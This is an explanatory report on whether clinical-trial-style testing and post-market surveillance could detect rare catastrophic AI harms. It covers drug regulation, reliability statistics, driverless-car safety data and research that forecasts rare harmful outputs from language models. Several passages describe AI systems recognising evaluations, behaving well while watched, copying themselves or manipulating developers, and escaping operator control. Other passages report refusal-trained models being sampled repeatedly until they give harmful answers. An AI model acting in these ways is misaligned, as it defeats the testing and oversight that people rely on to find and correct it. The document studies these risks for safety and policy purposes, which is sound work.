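# Whether Deployment Trials and Post-Market Surveillance Can Detect Rare Catastrophic AI Risks

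## How medical-style trials and surveillance work, and why they are said to miss catastrophe

Most countries require a company to test a new medicine on people in clinical trials before selling it. Once the medicine is on sale, the company must also carry out post-market surveillance, an organised search for harms from the product. Proposals to treat artificial intelligence the same way date back to at least 2017 and drew wide attention in 2023. Under such a scheme, a developer would run a deployment trial, a planned test of an AI system with real users or in real work, and would decide beforehand which outcomes to measure. After release, someone would collect evidence of harm and search it.

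People who worry mainly about catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or comparable damage, doubt that medical-style trials and surveillance would detect the dangers they have in mind in time for anyone to act. Medicine has long experience with this problem, so this section describes the medical procedure first.

### From first trial to withdrawal

Most of the AI proposals take the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their model. Before a drug company gives a new drug to any human, it files an application with the agency containing its animal data, manufacturing information and a plan for each study. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, a review team then has 30 days either to let the trials begin or to impose a "clinical hold", and it rarely imposes one.

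The trials get larger with each phase. Phase 1 takes 20 to 100 people and several months, and researchers adjust the dose to learn how much the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. About 70% of drugs go on to Phase 2, which involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. About a third of the drugs in Phase 2 reach Phase 3, which involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. Phase 3 supplies most of the safety data, because a side effect that nobody saw among a few hundred patients may turn up among a few thousand. Between 25% and 30% of drugs get past it. At these rates, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all three phases.

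The company next applies for approval to sell the drug, which requires adequate data from two large controlled trials. The regulator decides by weighing the harms in those data against the benefits. The company and the regulator have agreed in advance on the "end points", the outcomes that will count as success. Some end points are stand-ins for outcomes that take longer to measure. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) gives the example of a shrinking tumour, which doctors can measure much sooner than remission.

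Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, a Harvard study of how far the medical system would carry over to AI, call this arrangement "approval regulation". The regulator makes the firm run tests and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step. Many other rules require tests or restrict who may enter a market, but in approval regulation the two powers reinforce each other, because a firm that needs approval has a strong reason to test more than it otherwise would, and in the way the regulator wants.

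After approval, the regulator often orders further studies, known as Phase 4, with several thousand patients. It also collects data on adverse events, which are harms that follow the use of a product whether or not the product caused them. In passive surveillance, it waits for doctors, insurers and companies to send in reports. Active surveillance involves searching electronic health records for patterns that might suggest a drug is causing harm. If the evidence looks bad enough, the regulator can have the company change the label or add a warning, or it can take the drug off the market.

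Surveillance after approval is the weaker half of the system. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's power and record of success drop significantly once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite Moore and Furberg's study of new drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run studies after approval.

American drug regulation, including review before sale, grew in response to disasters. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but not block new drugs from being sold. Congress added a safety requirement in 1938, after a poisonous elixir killed more than a hundred people. It added a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, caused life-threatening birth defects in countries that allowed its sale.

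### Who wants the same for AI

The best-known request for FDA-style review of AI came on 16 May 2023, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. According to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that part of the AI community might, on purpose or by accident, use the technology "to kill all of us", and then to name two or three reforms. Marcus's first was "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment", and his second was a nimble monitoring agency. Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* reports that he wanted this agency to review systems before release, assess how they work in the real world and recall flawed ones. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) added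 that companies should pay for random or periodic audits, backed by enforcement. He was therefore proposing the medical model as a remedy for extinction, and people worried about extinction tend to think the model is least suited to that use.

At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for a licence for the most capable systems and specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as one for whether it can copy itself and escape. Such dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model *can* do something that could cause catastrophic harm, whereas a clinical trial counts the harms that occur in use.

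*Safe before sale* (2023), published later that year by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, contains the fullest plan. It draws on interviews with 20 experts and concerns foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other firms build their products. The institute compared these models with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices and judged their risks potentially just as severe. It recommended requiring approval before any foundation model goes on sale, with outside audits as a condition and perhaps a trial in real-world conditions. High-risk uses would need a second approval. After release, developers and the firms that use their models would have to disclose incidents, including near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), and regulators could compel them to restrict, suspend or retire a harmful model. The institute also conceded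 that the FDA's method, which developed around products with narrow uses, might not fully cover systemic risks or unexpected capabilities.

In August 2024, the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy in the United States, called "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and took no position on whether to create a new agency. It argued that FDA-style regulation best suits finished applications, such as hiring tools or diagnostic programs, because testers can establish what the product is for and whether it works. Nobody knows the full range of uses for a base model, and listing its possible harms beforehand may be intractable. For base models, the institute pointed instead to how financial regulation handles systemic risk.

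These proposals are now dated. Their standard example of an advanced model was GPT-4, and by July 2024 the AI Now Institute itself thought American approval rules of any kind looked distant. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a state safety bill for the largest models, and asked a group of academics for advice instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which they wrote in response, leaned more towards reporting than approval.

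That document borrows adverse event reporting from medicine. Developers would have to report harms, and users could do so voluntarily. A government body would receive the reports and pass them to agencies with the relevant expertise. The list of reportable harms would start short, to keep useful reports from getting lost among unimportant ones, and officials would extend it as they learned. For Bommasani and colleagues, the main attraction is that regulators need not know in advance what they are looking for. If the rules define an incident by the damage done, harm from an unforeseen cause still gets reported. The system is also fairly cheap, since companies bear reporting costs only when something goes wrong. They present it as a complement to controlled trials and other studies, and they warn that even mandatory reporting elsewhere has suffered from poor compliance.

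### What the medical system depends on

Copying a procedure helps only if the circumstances that made it work are also present. Carpenter and Ezell list those circumstances for medicine, and four of them directly affect whether anyone would detect a rare catastrophe.

Medical-style trials and surveillance depend partly on having an identifiable product. Thousands of patients take the same molecule, so a drug regulator can combine their experiences as evidence about that molecule. A frontier AI model is harder to treat as a single product because a downstream firm can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. Either change may alter the risk. It is then unclear whether last year's trial still applies, or whether two incident reports concern the same product.

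Medicine also deals with known kinds of harm. Many drugs strain the liver, so every drug regulator checks for liver damage, using established measurements and a long record of how it develops. Although a drug could in theory go wrong in endless ways, the list of harms to check for is manageable in practice. Frontier AI has no such list, and Carpenter and Ezell think regulators would have to consider events that have never happened and that nobody has imagined.

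The tests that drug regulators require also make it likely that harms will occur often enough for ordinary statistics to work. A researcher can compare the rate of liver damage in the treated and control groups because each has enough cases. Without enough cases, this comparison doesn't work, however careful the researcher is.

The last of the four is observable testing. A drug company cannot easily run a trial in secret or hide one afterwards, because it has to register the drug with the FDA and because hospitals, funders and independent scientists take part. Unapproved drugs are also hard to sell when insurers will pay only for listed products. An AI developer can train and test a model entirely on its own premises, although firms that rent out computing power may notice a large training run. A drug that fails its trials can be shelved and harm nobody, whereas someone could steal and run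 a model that its developer never released.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The conditions for it took most of a century to develop in medicine and might develop for AI too. They rank the lack of "well-established indicators of catastrophic risk" very high among the present obstacles. AI does not yet have an indicator comparable to liver enzymes in drug trials.

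### The argument that catastrophe slips through

*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, presented an early version of the opposing case three months before the Senate hearing. It describes a pattern Korzekwa kept seeing in policy proposals, in which a company builds a system, evaluates it, and then either deploys it or sends it back for more work. He thought this approach could not be relied on to protect against the major risks of advanced AI, though he welcomed such rules as part of a larger set. The wider argument now consists of three separate claims, two of which Korzekwa's essay supports.

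A trial can detect a harm only if it occurs during the trial, so very rare harms are likely to be missed. If a harm follows one use in many millions, a trial of a few thousand users will almost certainly record no cases, and its results will look the same as those for a harmless product. Korzekwa does not discuss rarity, and the claim follows more naturally from Carpenter and Ezell's point about frequency.

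Surveillance finds a harm only after it has happened to someone. In medicine this is still useful, because the first victims' cases protect people who would have taken the drug later. The argument against relying on it for AI is that some harms would leave no chance to apply the lesson, either because the first event is itself the catastrophe or because nobody can reverse it. Carpenter and Ezell, discussing regulation by trial and error, write that the worst risks, if they materialise, "may create conditions from which it is hard to escape". Korzekwa makes a related argument that a capable system could do serious damage while still in development, for instance by copying itself over the internet or by manipulating the people who work on it, so an inspection at release would come too late.

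Unlike a patient's liver in a drug trial, some sources of AI risk can adapt to being tested. An attacker who knows about a safeguard can work around it, and an AI system whose aims differ from its developer's has a reason to behave well while people are watching. Korzekwa gives an example from simulated evolution. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, he measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The rates held steady for a while, then began to climb again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test environment and to stop replicating when they met them. They had no intentions, so selection alone was enough to defeat the test. By 2025 there was evidence from frontier models as well. Bommasani and colleagues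 report that models can often detect an evaluation, but describe the effects so far as benign.

The main reason to separate these claims is that they call for different remedies. A larger trial would make rare harms easier to detect, but it would not make any harm reversible, and it might do very little about an opponent who waits for the trial to finish.

Critics answer that testers cannot check whether a test works for a danger nobody has observed, so rules based on such a danger are speculative. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, add that an approval regime for algorithms would be a recipe for "technological stagnation" and that society would lose real benefits.

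### Rare, irreversible, deliberate

Much of the disagreement is hard to follow because the phrase "catastrophic risk" combines three properties of a harm that vary independently: how often it occurs, whether anyone can undo it, and whether someone intends it. The examples below draw on the kinds of risk that the Ada Lovelace Institute and the California group describe. Their classification is a rough judgement, and frequency here means how often the harm occurs per use of the system.

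| Example | How often | Can anyone undo it? | Does someone intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot states a falsehood and the user later finds out | Common | Yes | No |
| Criminals clone a voice to trick a relative into sending money | Common | Often, if the money comes back | Yes |
| Someone makes and circulates a fake intimate image of a real person | Common | No | Yes |
| Many services depend on one model, and it fails | Rare | Mostly | No |
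| A chatbot's mistake leads a user to eat something poisonous and die | Rare | No | No |
| An attacker uses a model's help to release a dangerous pathogen | Rare | No | Yes |
| An AI system slips permanently out of its operators' control | Rare | Perhaps not | No person does, but the system may hide what it does |

The fake intimate image shows that a harm can be irreversible without being hard to detect. There are many victims and many reports, but surveillance cannot take the image back. The death from poisoning is also irreversible, yet drug regulators deal with such events all the time, and one report may be enough to prompt a correction that protects the next user. Irreversible harm to one person is therefore not enough to make a harm "too final to learn from" in the argument's sense. The first event must be so large, or so hard to contain, that the lesson comes too late for most of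 the people it could have helped.

How often people use a model to attack others can change suddenly even if the model stays the same, because it depends on who has access, what they want and what obstacles they face. By contrast, the rate of liver damage from a drug depends mostly on the drug and the people who take it.

Loss of control fits the table least well. Bommasani and colleagues class it as a malfunction because no human intends harm. But Korzekwa would expect the AI system involved to avoid behaviour that would give it away, so detecting it would be much more like detecting the attacker than the faulty chatbot.

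## How many trial uses it takes to see a rare harm

Suppose that each use of an AI system carries the same small chance, p, of causing a particular harm, and that no use affects any other. One use then passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and n uses in a row pass without harm with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that a trial of n uses shows the harm at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

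In a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) derived the same expression for software such as aircraft controls, counting each input to the program as a use. They also gave an approximation, 1 − e^(−np), which is accurate when p is small and n is large. If np is well below 1, the chance of seeing the harm is very close to np, so doubling the size of the trial roughly doubles it.

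The formula also shows what testers may conclude from a trial in which nothing went wrong. By convention, they rule out any rate of harm that would have given such a trial less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n uses without harm, equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, a regulator can be 95% confident that the drug causes it in fewer than one patient in 1,000, though a rate of one in 2,000 remains quite possible.

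### Rare per use and rare per year

If a harm follows one use in 10 million, a trial of 10,000 uses has a 0.1% chance of showing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, the developer would need a trial of 30 million uses. If the developer then releases the system and people use it a billion times a day, the harm will occur about 100 times a day, and the first case will typically occur within half an hour.

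If the harm occurred once per trillion uses, the same service would produce a case about every 1,000 days, and the chance of seeing one in the first year would be about 31%.

| Rate of harm | Chance that 10,000 trial uses show it | Clean uses needed to rule it out | Harms at a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 uses | Over 99.99% | 3,000 | 1 million a day |
| 1 in 10 million uses | 0.1% | 30 million | 100 a day |
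| 1 in 1 trillion uses | 0.000001% | 3 trillion | 1 every 1,000 days |

"Rare per use" and "rare per year" are thus different problems. Road deaths are an everyday example. According to Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. A test drive of any ordinary length would never reveal that driving kills people. But Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 of them died. Rarity per use is enough to defeat a trial, whereas only rarity per year defeats surveillance by numbers alone. (Somebody must still notice that 100 cases among a billion uses have a common cause, which is a problem of reporting.)

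Most catastrophic harms are rare per year, because a service that caused them often would be shut down. By the rule of three, an operator would have to run a service for 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that it causes catastrophes less than once a century. Having more users doesn't shorten the wait, because heavier use also lowers the rate per use that the operator has to demonstrate.

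### Attempts to prove very high reliability by testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A critical system on an airliner is usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft also carries many such systems.

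Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test of this kind would take for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies side by side would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought test budgets for such expensive systems would rarely cover more than ten copies.

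A developer might instead fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier debugging experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the programmers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.08% after they had removed six. If that trend continued perfectly, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard for aircraft, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns diminish because frequent faults appear first, so the ones that remain hardly ever appear. They cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A developer who patches every failure users report should expect similarly rare faults to remain.

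Testing faster than real time is more promising. Butler and Finelli found that if a system receives only one input a day in normal use, but a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. This doesn't help with flight computers, which already receive ten or more inputs a second. It may help with AI models, since a developer with enough computers can run millions of queries without any users. But as Butler and Finelli caution, someone has to decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. Many AI harms also can't be identified from the answer alone, because they depend on what a person does with it.

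In the best-known calculation, Kalra and Paddock asked how far a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. If the fleet had no fatal crashes, 275 million miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the human one. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. The distances are much shorter for injuries (3.9 million miles without one) and for crashes of any kind (1.6 million).

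Those are the minimum distances, because they assume a perfect record. If the fleet's death rate was similar to that of human drivers, it would have to drive 8.8 billion miles for developers to estimate the rate to within 20%. If the fleet was 20% safer than human drivers, developers would need 11 billion miles of driving, or about 500 years with the same 100 cars, to have an 80% chance of showing it. If it was only 5% safer, they would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of their cars by test-driving them before sale. They recommended other methods, such as simulation, along with pilot schemes and rules designed to change as evidence came in.

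Regulators had already stopped requiring a specific error rate for aircraft software because they judged that no available method could measure one with enough confidence. The certification guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote prescribes good engineering practice instead. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner with flight-critical digital controls, without being able to fully verify its software, as the authority's head of avionics admits in *Design for Validation*.

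### What driverless cars had shown by 2026

Ten years after the RAND study, one company has driven nearly enough miles to reach the study's lowest threshold for deaths. Waymo, a robotaxi firm that belongs to Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety page. It reached that total by running a taxi service with thousands of cars, a scale no trial before sale could have matched.

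However, at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a news report from Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. On that account the Waymo car did not cause the crash, but the human death rate in the RAND calculation counts every death, whoever is at fault. Even if this were the only death in the 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human figure of 1.09. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

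The evidence is much better for more frequent harms. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, independently checked a smaller sample. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. In Austin the cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers, though the institute warned that the sample there was small. Roughly as Kalra and Paddock predicted, the cars have driven enough miles to settle whether they reduce injuries in the places where they operate,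 but not whether they reduce deaths.

The institute's work also showed that the formula can be hard to use because n is often missing. American rules require operators to report crashes, but generally not their mileage. Researchers could calculate a meaningful crash rate for Waymo only because it volunteered its mileage, and no competitor did. David Harkey, the institute's president, said that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Incident reports for AI models have the same gap if nobody outside the company knows how many times people used the model.

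Waymo says it judges whether its cars are ready by a safety case, a structured argument that draws on several methods. This is separate from its mileage figures, which it describes as "retrospective validation."

### Where the formula breaks down

All these calculations assume that uses are independent and that the rate of harm stays constant, but neither assumption holds very well for an AI model.

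Every copy of a model has the same trained parameters, so a fault in one copy is a fault in all of them. The statistics still hold if ordinary variation in what people ask triggers the fault, but not if something outside the model, such as a news event, triggers it in many conversations at once. A harm that is rare per use can then also be rare per year. Suppose the average rate is still one harm in 10 million uses, but the harms arrive in bursts of 100,000. At a billion uses a day, a burst would come about once every 1,000 days, so anyone monitoring the service would usually see nothing for years and then 100,000 harms together.

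Clustering by user weakens a trial in a similar way. If 100 people use a system 100 times each, the trial contains 10,000 uses. But if the harm depends on something about the person, such as a mental illness that the system makes worse, the trial has a sample of only 100. If none of them is harmed, then by the rule of three the harm could still affect up to 3% of users.

Engineers have often tried to protect systems against software faults by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the outputs by vote. If the versions failed independently, simultaneous failures would be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more simultaneous failures than independence predicts. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are harder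 than others, so even programs written separately tend to fail on the same ones. A developer who uses one AI model to check another should also expect some simultaneous failures, especially if both models learned from similar data.

Butler and Finelli also show how easily a long record without joint failures can mislead people into thinking that software versions fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure is once in 10 million hours, a tester could run the system for 100 years, most likely see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

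Updating a model, strictly speaking, sets the count back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a repair can introduce a new fault, that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards. If the developer of the service with a billion uses a day replaces the model every month, each version gets about 30 billion uses. A month without harm supports an upper bound of one harm in 10 billion uses, which is 100 times too high to rule out a rate of one in a trillion. The developer may reasonably argue that the earlier months should count because the new version is almost the same as the old one, but that argument depends on how the model works, and the count of uses doesn't support it.

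The people and conditions in a trial also differ from those that come later. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system may be dependable at one site and unreliable at another, and in 1993 nobody knew how to test software in one setting and predict its reliability in a different one. Waymo's comparison with human drivers, for example, leaves out freeways and covers cities where it hardly ever snows, as auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) notes. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere to fix how its cars dealt with construction sites, a problem about which miles on quiet city streets had provided little evidence.

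Testers can see a rare harm after far fewer uses if they choose dangerous situations, such as difficult junctions for a car or distressed users for a chatbot. To work out the rate in normal use, they must then either know how often those situations arise in normal life or extrapolate from how readily particular queries produce the unwanted behaviour.

### How much prior evidence can help

Testers usually know something about a system before a trial, but the calculations so far assume they know nothing. An engineer who has built 20 similar bridges does not need to watch the 21st for a century, and it seems unreasonable to demand a trillion trial uses from a developer who has good evidence that a model is safe by design.

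Littlewood and Strigini work out how much such evidence can contribute, using Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it as results come in. They represent the prior belief by a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b. If the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another t hours is

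((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

To represent an assessor with no prior knowledge, the prior treats every failure rate as equally likely by setting a to 1 and b to 0, which simplifies the formula to t₀/(t₀ + t). This equals one half when t equals t₀, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. A system needs a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of surviving a billion more. This prior also reproduces the rule of three, since it leaves a 5% probability that the true rate exceeds 3/t₀.

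Prior evidence enters through b. With a still equal to 1, b acts as a credit of failure-free hours that the assessor grants before the test begins. The same arithmetic works for uses. Ruling out a harm rate of one in 10 million takes 30 million clean uses, but if knowledge of the design justifies a credit of 29 million, a trial of one million clean uses is enough. Nearly all of the assurance then comes from the credit.

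Littlewood and Strigini illustrate how demanding this is. Suppose an assessor wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. One seemingly modest choice of a and b gives that result. But the same choice implies that the assessor already put the chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

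A short trial in which no harm occurs does little to reassure someone who is worried. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw which causes harm once in 10 million uses. After 10,000 uses without harm, by Bayes' rule, that probability falls only to 9.99%. After 30 million, it would be about 0.6%.

Littlewood and Strigini consider several possible sources for this credit. One is the developer's track record. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product n times out of n, and the assessor started with no opinion, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 11/12, so the chance of failure is about 8%. This also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of resemblance for software. Structural engineers can add a safety margin by making a beam stronger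 than it needs to be. Software has no clear equivalent, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than under too much load. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong about the world. Simple designs and small changes from a trusted predecessor help more, if the developer is willing to accept them. Combining several kinds of evidence also helps, though in their view not dramatically.

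Frontier AI models are unlikely to earn this credit because they are complex, a new one may differ a good deal from the last, and no one has written a complete specification of harmless behaviour that a proof could use. The most promising basis for a strong prior is probably evidence that a model lacks some ability altogether. For example, a model that cannot help anyone make a pathogen will not do so however many people ask.

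Where the credit is unavailable, Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. They report that under British nuclear guidelines, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its designers claimed. Plants had to get the rest of their safety from separate mechanisms. By the rule of three, a tester can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands with about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible. Two mechanisms that each meet this standard would fail together once in 100 million demands, provided their failures are independent.

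## Predicting rare failures from small tests

Testers lose evidence if they record only whether each use of a model went wrong. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse the same dangerous request a thousand times and then comply. Testers who know how close the model came to complying each time can learn about failures even from a trial that had none.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them, according to the AI model that graded the answers.

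The chance that one given query draws a specified unwanted behaviour from a model is the query's elicitation probability. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to forecast failures in deployments up to hundreds of times larger than their tests. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries:

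- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour if the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities.

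These measures can differ widely. If each of 10,000 queries has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the worst-query risk is only 0.01% and no query crosses the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one query has a 90% chance and the rest have none, both risks are 90%. A developer could eliminate the risk in the second case by blocking one query, but doing so in the first case would barely reduce it.

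### An earlier attempt on very small models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability of failures too rare to find by ordinary sampling. They fed strings of random words or code fragments to models with one, two or four layers, tiny by current standards, and asked how often a model would choose a particular next word. They measured the true frequencies by running about 4.3 billion random inputs, and picked words with frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

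One family of methods, importance sampling, picks inputs likely to trigger the rare output, then gives each less weight to correct for having picked it too often. The other, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the rare output. Both gave better estimates than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the output, and when the search fails the estimate will probably be zero, which is why Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation.

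### Fitting and extending the line

Jones and colleagues also extrapolate, but from the elicitation probabilities of full-sized models. The tester takes a sample of, say, 1,000 queries and estimates the elicitation probability of each. If the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, the tester can calculate this directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Otherwise, the tester runs each query many times and counts the bad answers.

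The tester then converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Most elicitation probabilities lie close to zero, and the score spreads them out. With natural logarithms, one in a million becomes −2.63, 1% becomes −1.53 and 50% becomes 0.37.

Next, the tester ranks the scores. The highest of 1,000 scores represents roughly a one in 1,000 query, and the tenth highest a one in 100 query. The share of queries that score above a given level is called the survival probability, S. Jones and colleagues plot log S against the score for the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

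log S = aψ + b

The worst query in a deployment of n queries should be roughly a one-in-n query. The tester therefore sets S to 1/n, solves for the forecast score, −(log n + b)/a, and converts it back into a probability. To forecast behaviour frequency, the tester finds how rare a query must be for the line to reach the chosen threshold. To forecast aggregate risk, the tester simulates a deployment by drawing probabilities at random from the measured values and the extended line.

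A straight line on this plot means that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent of the worst query's probability shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and extending the line assumes that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

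| How rare the query is | Its elicitation probability | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Extended line |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Extended line |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.5% | Extended line |

If the model had answered each of the 1,000 test queries once, the tester would almost certainly have seen no failures.

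The reason to expect a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from a shorter record. Its central theorem concerns the highest value in a large sample. If the distribution of that highest value settles into a stable shape as the sample grows, after suitable rescaling, the shape must belong to one of three families. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding a level x is

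1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, this is very nearly e^(−(x − μ)/β), and the logarithm of that is −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x. The other two families don't give straight lines. One has a heavier tail, so extreme scores lie above the line, and the other has a ceiling that no score can pass.

Jones and colleagues give only an informal argument for expecting the Gumbel family. They point out that a language model's prediction error falls along a predictable curve as developers train it with more computing power, and that picking the worst query from an ever larger pool is also a kind of optimisation. The theorem describes what happens as samples grow without limit, so only experiments can show whether the line works with 1,000 queries.

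### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each question, then measured how likely four models were to reply with one particular sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecasts with the measured values. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores (a log-normal model of the probabilities) instead of a line to the ten highest scores.

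| Result | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude (about 50-fold) | 2.4 (about 250-fold) |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, behaviour frequency | About 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Average error, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline was too low more often, which is the more dangerous mistake because it falsely reassures the developer. Across all settings, the line's worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues report 86% in their introduction, but that figure is for one setting, misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

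The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, even though 72% were within one. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or about 3,000-fold. The probabilities involved were mostly tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. But a developer who relies on a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of the large misses.

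Requiring one exact sentence is also artificial, since a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each query 100 or 500 times and counted the answers that contained a key term. The average forecast error for the worst query fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 1.5-fold, though these deployments had at most 10,000 queries and the probabilities were larger. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a deployment query did, the forecasts predicted this three times out of four.

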